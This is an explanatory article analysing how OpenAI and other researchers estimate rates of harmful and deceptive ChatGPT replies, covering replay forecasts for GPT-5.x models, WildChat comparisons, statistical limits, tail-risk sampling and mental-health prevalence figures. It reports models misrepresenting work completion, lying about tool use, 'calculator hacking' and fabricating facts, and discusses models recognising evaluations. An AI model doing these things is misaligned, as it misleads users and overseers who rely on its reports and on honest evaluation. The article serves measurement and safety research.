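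The method simulates only one reply per conversation, after earlier turns with the old model. It therefore misses cases where the new model would gradually lead a user somewhere the old one wouldn't have. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in the estimates. Even so, grading single replies is poorly suited to measuring harms that build up over weeks of conversation.

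Before they settle the list of categories, the researchers run an automated audit that searches the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has defined yet. Yu and colleagues found that only 2 of their 210 safety benchmarks look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. In hindsight, the audit would have caught the one new kind that OpenAI knows of in this period, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This single success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the audit would catch a rarer one.

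The study covers four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They forecast rates for that model in 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool.

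All these rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats, attached files, the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's employees, and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. It also covers only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason before they answer. The baseline could be very different in a companion app built on the API, or in temporary chats, which people may open because a subject is sensitive. The study doesn't show whether those rates are higher or lower.

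### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
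| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

"Fabricated facts" means the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The grader found this in about one in 310 GPT-5.4 replies. "Emotional reliance" means encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot in a harmful way.

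The forecast for violent wrongdoing was exactly right, and the one for lying about tools was close, even though the rate of such lying tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. It implied that the behaviour would almost vanish, but the rate tripled to 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

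Across all three forecast releases, the 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the outcomes on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because actual rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, and any forecast that has fabricated facts as common and extremism as rare will correlate strongly with them. The published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 categories give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

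### Whether the simulation beats simpler forecasts

The most important comparison is therefore between the simulation and the assumption of no change, which the researchers had registered in advance as their main test. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of cases the grader later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66).

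A few common categories dominate that average. The simulation's good forecast for lying about tools improved its score considerably, but its forecast that the rate of fabricated facts would halve worsened the score by about as much. Most of its remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking. Without that category, the two methods would have scored almost equally.

The simulation was more likely to outperform an assumption of no change in categories where rates changed more. Its error was smaller in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This is partly inevitable, since assuming no change is fairly accurate when rates change little. But evaluators don't know before a release which categories will change most, so they can't tell which of the simulation's forecasts are more likely to outperform that assumption.

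The same problem affects the study's most prominent result, which concerns only whether a rate will go up or down. For large changes in disallowed content, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). The elicited rates that OpenAI publishes for its models, which are based on "challenging prompts", did so in 7 of 13 (54%). The 13 cases come from three releases and nine categories, and they are again the cases where the production rate turned out to change by a factor of at least 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

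Extremism accounts for most of that gap. The challenging prompts recorded 0.0% for all four models, which the researchers count as wrong in all three comparisons, while the simulation was right in all three. This scoring is fair, because a test that always returns zero cannot detect a change. Without extremism, the simulation leads by 17 to 16 out of 24 over all comparisons, and by 9 to 7 out of 10 for the large changes. But luck may have helped the simulation on extremism, because its simulated rates were all below 2 per 100,000, or at most four cases in a sample of 200,000 replies.

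It is fairer to select the cases where the forecast shows a large change, because an evaluator can see those before release. In the published figures, the simulated rate differs between the old and new models by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases. The actual rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of them. One of those 10 barely counts, because the simulated rate for self-harm fell by more than 80% from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, while the actual rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0. In this small sample, large forecast changes were useful for predicting the direction of the actual change but predicted its size poorly.

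OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use this second set, so the forecasts were blind but not all made before release. Afterwards, the team found two mistakes, and correcting them made the simulation look worse on both comparisons. One was a typo in the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, entered as 74 instead of 267.7.

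| Version | Better than no change | Better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, blind | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts OpenAI made before release therefore did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the last figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Such a full account is unusual, and was possible only because they had registered the forecasts.

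### Errors from the simulation and errors from changed conversations

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed after the release or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. The researchers separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4's *own* conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between that rate and the production rate must come from the simulated environment, apart from chance, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

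forecast ÷ actual = (5.4 on 5.2's conversations ÷ 5.4 on its own conversations) × (5.4 on its own conversations ÷ actual)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel, for example if the model's rate is 50% higher on the old conversations than on the new ones but the simulated environment lowers it by a third.

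The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment alone must therefore have lowered the rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold, which is plausible because that behaviour depends on how the browser tool responds. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since fixed this mismatch.

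For at least one category, switching from GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4's changed the rate by a factor of about 2.5, with the same model in the same environment. This is a direct estimate of how much a shift in the mix of conversations can change a rate. Some of the change may be chance, and some may come from the older model's replies, which remain in the conversations that the new model continues. Anyone comparing two models' production rates would still attribute the whole change to the new model.

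For some categories, the error is stable enough to correct. The forecasts for harassment were 55%, 52% and 58% of the actual rate in the three releases. If OpenAI had scaled up the GPT-5.4 forecast to correct for the average shortfall in the previous two releases, it would have predicted about 68 per 100,000 instead of 36.5. The actual rate was 63.4. This correction would not work for sexual content, where the forecast was 23% too high for GPT-5.1 and less than half the actual rate for GPT-5.2.

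All four models belong to one series, each was released within months of the last, and the product around them stayed much the same. Changes in the conversations had a small effect across these releases, but the effect may be larger when a release adds a voice, a new set of tools or a new group of users. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work for such a release.

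### Drift while the model stays the same

Rates also changed in the weeks between releases, and in the median category they changed more than they did from one model to the next. This weekly comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data cover only two weeks.

A moderate difference between two models, such as a 30% rise in one category, is therefore weak evidence that the newer one behaves worse. The more than threefold jump in hate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is harder to explain this way. A baseline for ChatGPT should be reported with the dates it covers.

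OpenAI was changing the models' instructions and settings in those months, so a change in the rate may not mean that users changed what they asked for. If the rate doubled in one week, the cause could be students returning from holiday or an edit to the instructions. An edit to the instructions would be a real change in how the product behaves, and standardising by topic would not remove its effect.

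Chance is another possible cause. GPT-5's sample of about 200,000 conversations covers 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a category with a true rate of 5 per 100,000 would produce less than one case a week on average, and its weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed. Drift would be much easier to distinguish from noise for fabricated facts, which would have dozens of cases a week.

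One could separate these causes by replaying conversations from different weeks with a single model and fixed instructions. Any variation beyond chance would then come from the conversations. The researchers didn't do this week by week, but the simulation allows a similar comparison between models. In production, the rate of sexual content rose from 88.7 with GPT-5.2 to 110.2 with GPT-5.4. In simulation, it was 100.3 for GPT-5.2 and 92.1 for GPT-5.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if the model had stayed much the same while its use or its settings changed, but a flaw in the simulated environment could also produce it.

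The researchers sampled conversations from a long period of earlier use, which may even out seasonal effects. They now think more recent conversations might have given better forecasts, so they suggest using the most recent ones.

### Whether models recognise a replayed conversation

Another weakness of elicited rates is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. It did the same for at least 98.9% of transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests, including coding tasks and tests for deceptive scheming. Many of these tests were recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question.

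Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of the scheming tests. The low figure for simulated conversations removes one reason why a rate from a conventional test might not apply to ordinary use, though it doesn't prove that the model behaves identically in simulated and real conversations.

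### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat requires only its text, but a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends network requests, and a single task can involve hundreds of these steps. An evaluator can rarely restore all the files and systems involved to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model use live systems instead would risk it deleting data or leaking secrets during the evaluation.

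OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, which had originally used GPT-5.4 and were replayed with the newer GPT-5.5. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. To check realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick out the real one. GPT-5.4 chose wrongly in 11.6% of pairs when the simulating model had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

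OpenAI reports that when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use, just about within the margin of error. The study forecast more misbehaviour from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 in most categories, but doesn't report whether this happened. The sample comes from the staff of an AI company, and only from sessions where a full copy of the code was available. A baseline from that group may be a poor guide to how often an agent misbehaves when a hobbyist lets it run freely on a home computer.

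### WildChat as a public substitute

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's conversations. Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting misbehaviour rates differed from ChatGPT's production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

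*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined the WildChat forecasts more closely, using five OpenAI models. On a log scale, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. But errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that the paper links to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background. Two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. People in 2023 weren't asking chatbots to do long tasks with tools, so WildChat gives those contexts almost no weight.

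Outsiders also cannot see the models' private reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Without that reasoning, the average error on the misalignment categories in the main study grew from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll's error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

The main advantage of WildChat is that everyone can test models on the same conversations. Production rates from two companies differ partly because their users differ, and neither company can show the other its logs. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on the same 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically.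 Both may be measuring general quality, since a model that follows instructions carelessly will do badly on either. The judge might also favour models from its own company. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but both are OpenAI models. WildChat forecasts have been checked against production rates only for ChatGPT. For the other three companies, the comparison shows how models behave on one old set of conversations, which may be very different from how they behave with their own users.

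### What a sample cannot rule out

If a sample contains no case of some harmful output, the true rate may still be above zero. Suppose that it is p, and that the n replies in the sample are independent. The chance of seeing no case is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a sample of n replies contains no misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding no cases in the sample would be less than 5%.

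| Replies with no case | Upper limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | 43 |
| 100,000 | 3 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 |
| 700,000 | 0.43 |

Even the lowest of these limits allows many harmful replies from a product as large as ChatGPT. If a model gives a billion replies a day and 0.43 per 100,000 are harmful, it produces about 4,300 harmful replies daily. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would still have a one in twenty chance of containing no harmful ones.

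The limit also applies only to the sample as a whole, not to any group within it. If 1% of those 700,000 replies went to users in some vulnerable group, the sample contains 7,000 replies to that group, and finding no case among them leaves an upper limit of 43 per 100,000. A company can therefore truthfully report that it found nothing in 700,000 replies while knowing very little about the people most at risk. The sample provides no limit for the traffic it excludes. The formula also assumes that the grader recognises every case. If the grader catches only half, each limit doubles.

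The limit is weaker for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers assumed that their audit reliably notices a new kind only once it appears ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found none. Under those assumptions, this rules out new kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000, a rate at which the sample would be expected to contain 20 cases.

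Taking more samples is an inefficient way to lower the limit, since a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many replies. The alternative is to examine more replies where harm is likely and then correct the estimate for that selection. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions, and OpenAI has described a tool called LASER that uses simple classifiers to help choose which data to examine.

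Such a correction can be wrong if the search misses harmful replies. In an invented example, a classifier flags 1% of conversations as risky, and a grader finds 20 harmful replies among 100,000 flagged ones. The flagged conversations then contribute 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 per 100,000 to the overall rate, which is far too little for an ordinary sample of that size to measure. If the grader also checks 100,000 unflagged conversations and finds nothing, the upper limit on their rate is still 3 per 100,000, and they make up 99% of all use. The unflagged conversations could therefore contribute up to about 15 times as much to the overall rate as the flagged ones. To claim a low overall rate, the company needs good evidence that the classifier misses very little.

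### Estimating the chance of a rare reply to one prompt

Chatbots answer partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful reply on the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that trying each prompt once can miss many of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no trick wording. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when they always chose the most probable next word. When the researchers allowed normal randomness and tried each request 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%, a difference between the models that the first test didn't show.

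Ten thousand tries per prompt is too many for routine use, so the researchers use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. They then sample from the unsafe version and give each harmful reply a weight, which is the probability of that reply under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. With k samples, the estimate is

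estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p_original(x) ÷ p_unsafe(x)] × h(x)

where h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten, and that the ratio is the same for every harmful reply. Then 500 samples from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful replies, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original would probably contain no harmful reply at all.

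The method works best if the unsafe version stays close to the original, because otherwise a few replies with huge weights dominate the result. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models or let the unsafe one write only the beginning of a reply, choosing the settings on a tenth of the requests. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The technique also worked for flattery and invented facts, each tested on 20 leading questions.

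Some estimates are far lower, down to a few in a trillion, and 10,000 ordinary tries cannot confirm or refute them. An estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version hardly ever produces the particular kind of harmful reply that the original would give.

Small changes in wording had large effects on the probability of a harmful reply. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to bypass the safeguards. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the most effective rewording of one question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to 19%. The probability for one exact prompt is therefore a poor guide to the probability for other prompts, even those with the same meaning.

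To deal with this, they estimate risk over many prompts at once. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful reply is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests, and the formula predicted the results on the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "new" prompts were probably variants of requests they had already measured, while real users would ask things that resemble none of those requests.

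The method needs access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. It also doesn't measure how often people send a given prompt. Turning these probabilities into a production rate would require averaging them over a representative sample of real messages, nearly all of which are harmless and have probabilities very close to zero. Angell and colleagues leave this for future work, but OpenAI could attempt it because it has both the messages and the models.

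## ChatGPT: how often conversations show signs of suicide risk or psychosis

Estimating total harm requires knowing how often people send messages that a chatbot might answer badly, and how often it does answer them badly. For messages about suicide and severe mental illness, the best public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They count signs of distress in what users write, whether the reply was excellent or dangerous, so they measure exposure rather than harm.

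### Shares of users and shares of messages

In October 2025, OpenAI published the share of users and the share of messages that showed signs of each kind of distress. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* converted these shares into weekly totals, using the company's figures of about 800 million users and 18 billion messages a week.

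| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 1.8 million |
| Suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 9 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 5.4 million |

Gizmodo added up the users showing each sign and got nearly 3 million people. The real total is lower because, according to OpenAI, some people show more than one sign.

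The two suicide figures use different definitions. Users are counted if a conversation contains explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the much broader message count includes any message with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Someone who writes that they sometimes wish they wouldn't wake up may add to the message count without adding to the user count. Dividing 9 million messages by 1.2 million users therefore doesn't give the number of messages per person at risk. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thoughts is probably higher than 0.15%, but OpenAI gives no figure for it.

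The user shares also cover only one week. For a stable user base, the share of users showing signs of suicide risk over a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed them every week, to 7.8%, if different people did each week.

A weekly count of users also ignores how much each person writes, since it counts each person at most once. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025 and whose human therapist did not know she was suicidal. She had exchanged nearly 1,800 pages of messages with ChatGPT over several months.

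OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they could change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed. It does not appear to have updated them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a newer total of 900 million ChatGPT users and describes new tests that simulate long conversations, but contains no new estimates of these shares. NPR's article, published in August 2026, still used the 0.15% share, which comes to 1.35 million people a week at the newer total. This assumes that people who joined after October 2025 are in crisis as often as earlier users were.

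### Counting rare signs with an imperfect grader

Nobody can read 18 billion messages a week, so OpenAI uses an automated system to flag signs of suicide risk or psychosis. Two numbers describe how well such a system works: sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and specificity, the share of other messages it leaves unflagged.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 messages show real signs of psychosis, the share OpenAI estimates. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 messages, or about 1,000. Only about 8% of the 1,090 flagged messages show real signs of psychosis, and the raw count is about 11 times the true number.

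An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for this. If p is the true share of cases, then

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which gives 0.0001, or 100 cases per million.

When cases are this rare, the corrected estimate is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. If the analyst assumed a specificity of 99.91% instead of 99.90%, the estimate would double to about 210 cases per million. At 99.89%, it would fall below zero. People would have to check about 400,000 harmless messages by hand to measure the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, and the uncertainty would still be as large as the share they wanted to estimate.

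It is easier to have clinicians read the flagged messages and count the real cases. They would find 90, and dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 90% gives the correct total of 100. But to measure the sensitivity, someone has to find the cases the grader missed, which in the example are 10 messages among almost a million unflagged ones.

The same grader is much more reliable when true cases are common. The table shows its reliability at three shares of true cases. The companion app is hypothetical.

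| Messages | True cases per million | Flagged per million | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, psychosis or mania | 100 | 1,090 | 8% |
| ChatGPT, suicide risk | 500 | 1,450 | 31% |
| Companion app, suicide risk | 20,000 | 18,980 | 95% |

Suicide risk is 40 times as common in the companion app as in ChatGPT, but the grader flags only 13 times as many messages. False alarms raise the flag rate by roughly the same amount in every context, which makes contexts look more alike than they are. Splitting the data by context doesn't remove this error, so the analyst has to correct each context's rate separately. The grader's error rates may also differ between contexts. For example, a grader that works well on ordinary chat might often mistake a crime writer's dialogue for a threat.

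OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It does not publish its rates of false alarms and missed cases, or say whether it corrected the shares for them. A grader with 99.9% specificity would flag about 0.1% of messages even if nobody had psychosis, so the psychosis figure of 0.01% cannot be the raw output of such a grader. Either OpenAI's grader raises far fewer false alarms or the company removed many of them afterwards.

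The psychosis flags appear to be concentrated among fewer users than random errors would produce, which is some reason to think they are not just scattered errors. With 18 billion messages a week from 800 million people, the average user sends 22.5. If a grader flagged 0.01% of messages at random, about 0.22% of users would receive at least one flag. OpenAI's figure is 0.07% of users, with about three flags each. Real episodes would produce this pattern, but so would repeated mistakes about the same person, such as someone who spent the week writing a story about a character with delusions. The argument assumes that OpenAI used the same labels to count users and messages.

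### Falls in undesired replies and scores on hard tests

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80%. It defines an undesired reply as one that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines for these conversations, which can include replies that don't encourage suicide or self-harm.

OpenAI measured the improvement in ChatGPT's replies in three ways. It estimated the change in real traffic, ran an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic, and had clinicians compare replies. The first two methods compared the version released on 3 October 2025 with the version from 15 August. The clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o, an older default model.

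| Topic | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Undesired share on the hard test | Fall on the hard test | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 73% → 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% → 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 3% | 94% | 42% |

The real-traffic column gives no starting rate, so nobody outside OpenAI can use it to calculate the number of undesired replies. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% of replies, or from 1% to 0.35%. With 9 million weekly messages showing signs of suicidal thoughts, that would leave 315,000 undesired replies a week in the first case and 31,500 in the second.

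The test percentages have a starting rate but don't describe ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI admitted ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. That matches the October model's failure rate on the hard suicide test, which measured compliance with all of the desired behaviour.

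Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate improvement. A chatbot's answers vary partly at random, so the old model failed some cases by chance. A new model that was no better on average would still do better on the cases the old one failed. This may be one reason failures in conversations about psychosis fell by 89% on the test but 65% in real traffic.

Even tests of the same topic can give different results. The addendum reports two other self-harm tests, one on users who express intent and one on users who ask for instructions. The failure rate fell by 47% on the first (from 12.6% to 6.7%) and by 44% on the second (from 19.5% to 11.0%), compared with 61% on the test in the announcement.

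OpenAI has since added its mental health and emotional reliance tests to what its *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* for GPT-5.1 calls "baseline safety metrics". These are test scores for comparing models and don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The software developer Willison (2025) complained that the company gives almost no detail about the tests beyond their category names. Newer scores have the same limitation. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

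Experts also disagree about which replies are bad. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether a reply was desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. Some of this agreement would happen by chance. Two clinicians who each called half of the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. If each called a fifth undesirable at random, they would agree 68% of the time, so 71% agreement could be barely better than guessing.

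This disagreement can make real progress look smaller. Two clinicians who are each right 85% of the time, and who err independently, would agree on about 75% of replies. If the true share of bad replies fell from 23% to 8%, a drop of 65%, these clinicians would report a fall from 31% to 21%, a drop of only a third, because they would wrongly reject many good replies from both models. Such errors may partly explain why the clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests did.

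### From OpenAI's shares to a US trend

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate whether chatbots in general were becoming more or less harmful to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Their method starts with a "monitoring question", their name for the four-part template introduced earlier (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). Conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm count as the exposure, and those that get a bad response count as the harm.

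The researchers estimate harm and exposure separately and sort the evidence for each into four tiers:

1. An authoritative source gives the number directly, as crash filings do for cars.
2. No source gives the number, but the analyst can build it from several partial ones.
3. Experts have to suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or the experts can't agree.

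The confidence in the final result is that of the weaker estimate. The direction of the two trends then determines the classification:

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

A fifth label, "Unclassifiable", covers cases where either trend is too small or too uncertain to call.

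For self-harm, both estimates are Tier 2. Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They counted the 18% who live in the United States, then scaled up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main platforms. This gave 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week and added up the weeks. They then multiplied by the share of bad responses, which they estimated at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

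These steps produce the yearly totals given earlier, in which exposure rose from 4 million to 12 million conversations and harm rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew by a factor of 1.67 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per exposure fell to 1.67 ÷ 3 = 0.56 of its earlier level. The paper inverts the division, printing "3/1.7 = 0.55", but the result is essentially right. The paper classifies the trajectory as "Mitigating" because exposure rose while harm per exposure fell.

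To test how firm this label is, the researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew random values roughly within those limits and classified each draw. Their formula classified about 82% of the draws as Mitigating and 14% as Escalating. To reflect doubt about the direction of the trend, the paper then subtracts the 14% from the 82% and divides the remaining 68% or so between the two labels in proportion to their original shares. The published weights of 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating and 31.6% for Unclassifiable are therefore adjusted confidence scores, not the shares of draws that received each label.

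The researchers' other worked cases show how much the method depends on available data. They could not classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, or deepfake investment scams. For self-driving cars, reported incidents fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers gave Mitigating a weight of 91%. But the US road-safety regulator narrowed its reporting rules in June 2025, so some of that fall may come from minor crashes that companies no longer had to report. The method assumes that biases stay constant between the two periods, so a change in reporting rules can distort the result even when the data are better.

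### What the trend depends on

The self-harm trend depends on fewer inputs than it seems to. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. When they divided harm by exposure, the exposure cancelled out:

harm ÷ exposure = (users × 0.15% × bad share) ÷ (users × 0.15%) = bad share

If OpenAI had published 0.05% or 0.5% instead of 0.15%, all the totals would change, but harm per exposure would not, and the ratio would still be 0.56. The number of users affects the ratio only by setting how much weight each month gets in the yearly average. The claim that chatbots became less harmful per conversation therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that bad responses fell from 60% to 20% and then 8%.

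Because of this cancellation, the random draws also misrepresent the uncertainty. The researchers drew harm and exposure independently, although they had calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would raise or lower both together and leave their ratio almost unchanged, so the ratio's uncertainty comes mainly from the shares of bad responses.

Mengesha and colleagues apply OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15% to both years, so their exposure trend is wrong if the share of users in crisis changed. If only 0.05% of users had been in crisis in 2024, exposure would have grown ninefold instead of threefold. If 0.45% had been, it would not have grown at all. An error that large is possible because ChatGPT's users changed a great deal in those two years, but exposure probably rose.

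The shares of bad responses are much less certain, because they come from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations. The estimated 65% fall in bad responses in real traffic supports the last drop, from 20% to 8% (a 60% fall). No published figure from real traffic supports the earlier drop from 60% to 20%, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. That drop matters most, because the 60% applies to all of 2024 and the first seven months of 2025.

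OpenAI's clinicians found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. This is a reason to doubt the assumed fall in the share of undesired answers from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%. If the October share was 8% and the clinicians were right about the improvement, GPT-4o's share was about 17%. Harm per exposure would then have fallen by only about 15% between 2024 and 2025. With the researchers' own formula and uncertainty factors, the weight of Mitigating drops from 58.6% to about 13%, and that of Unclassifiable rises to 78%.

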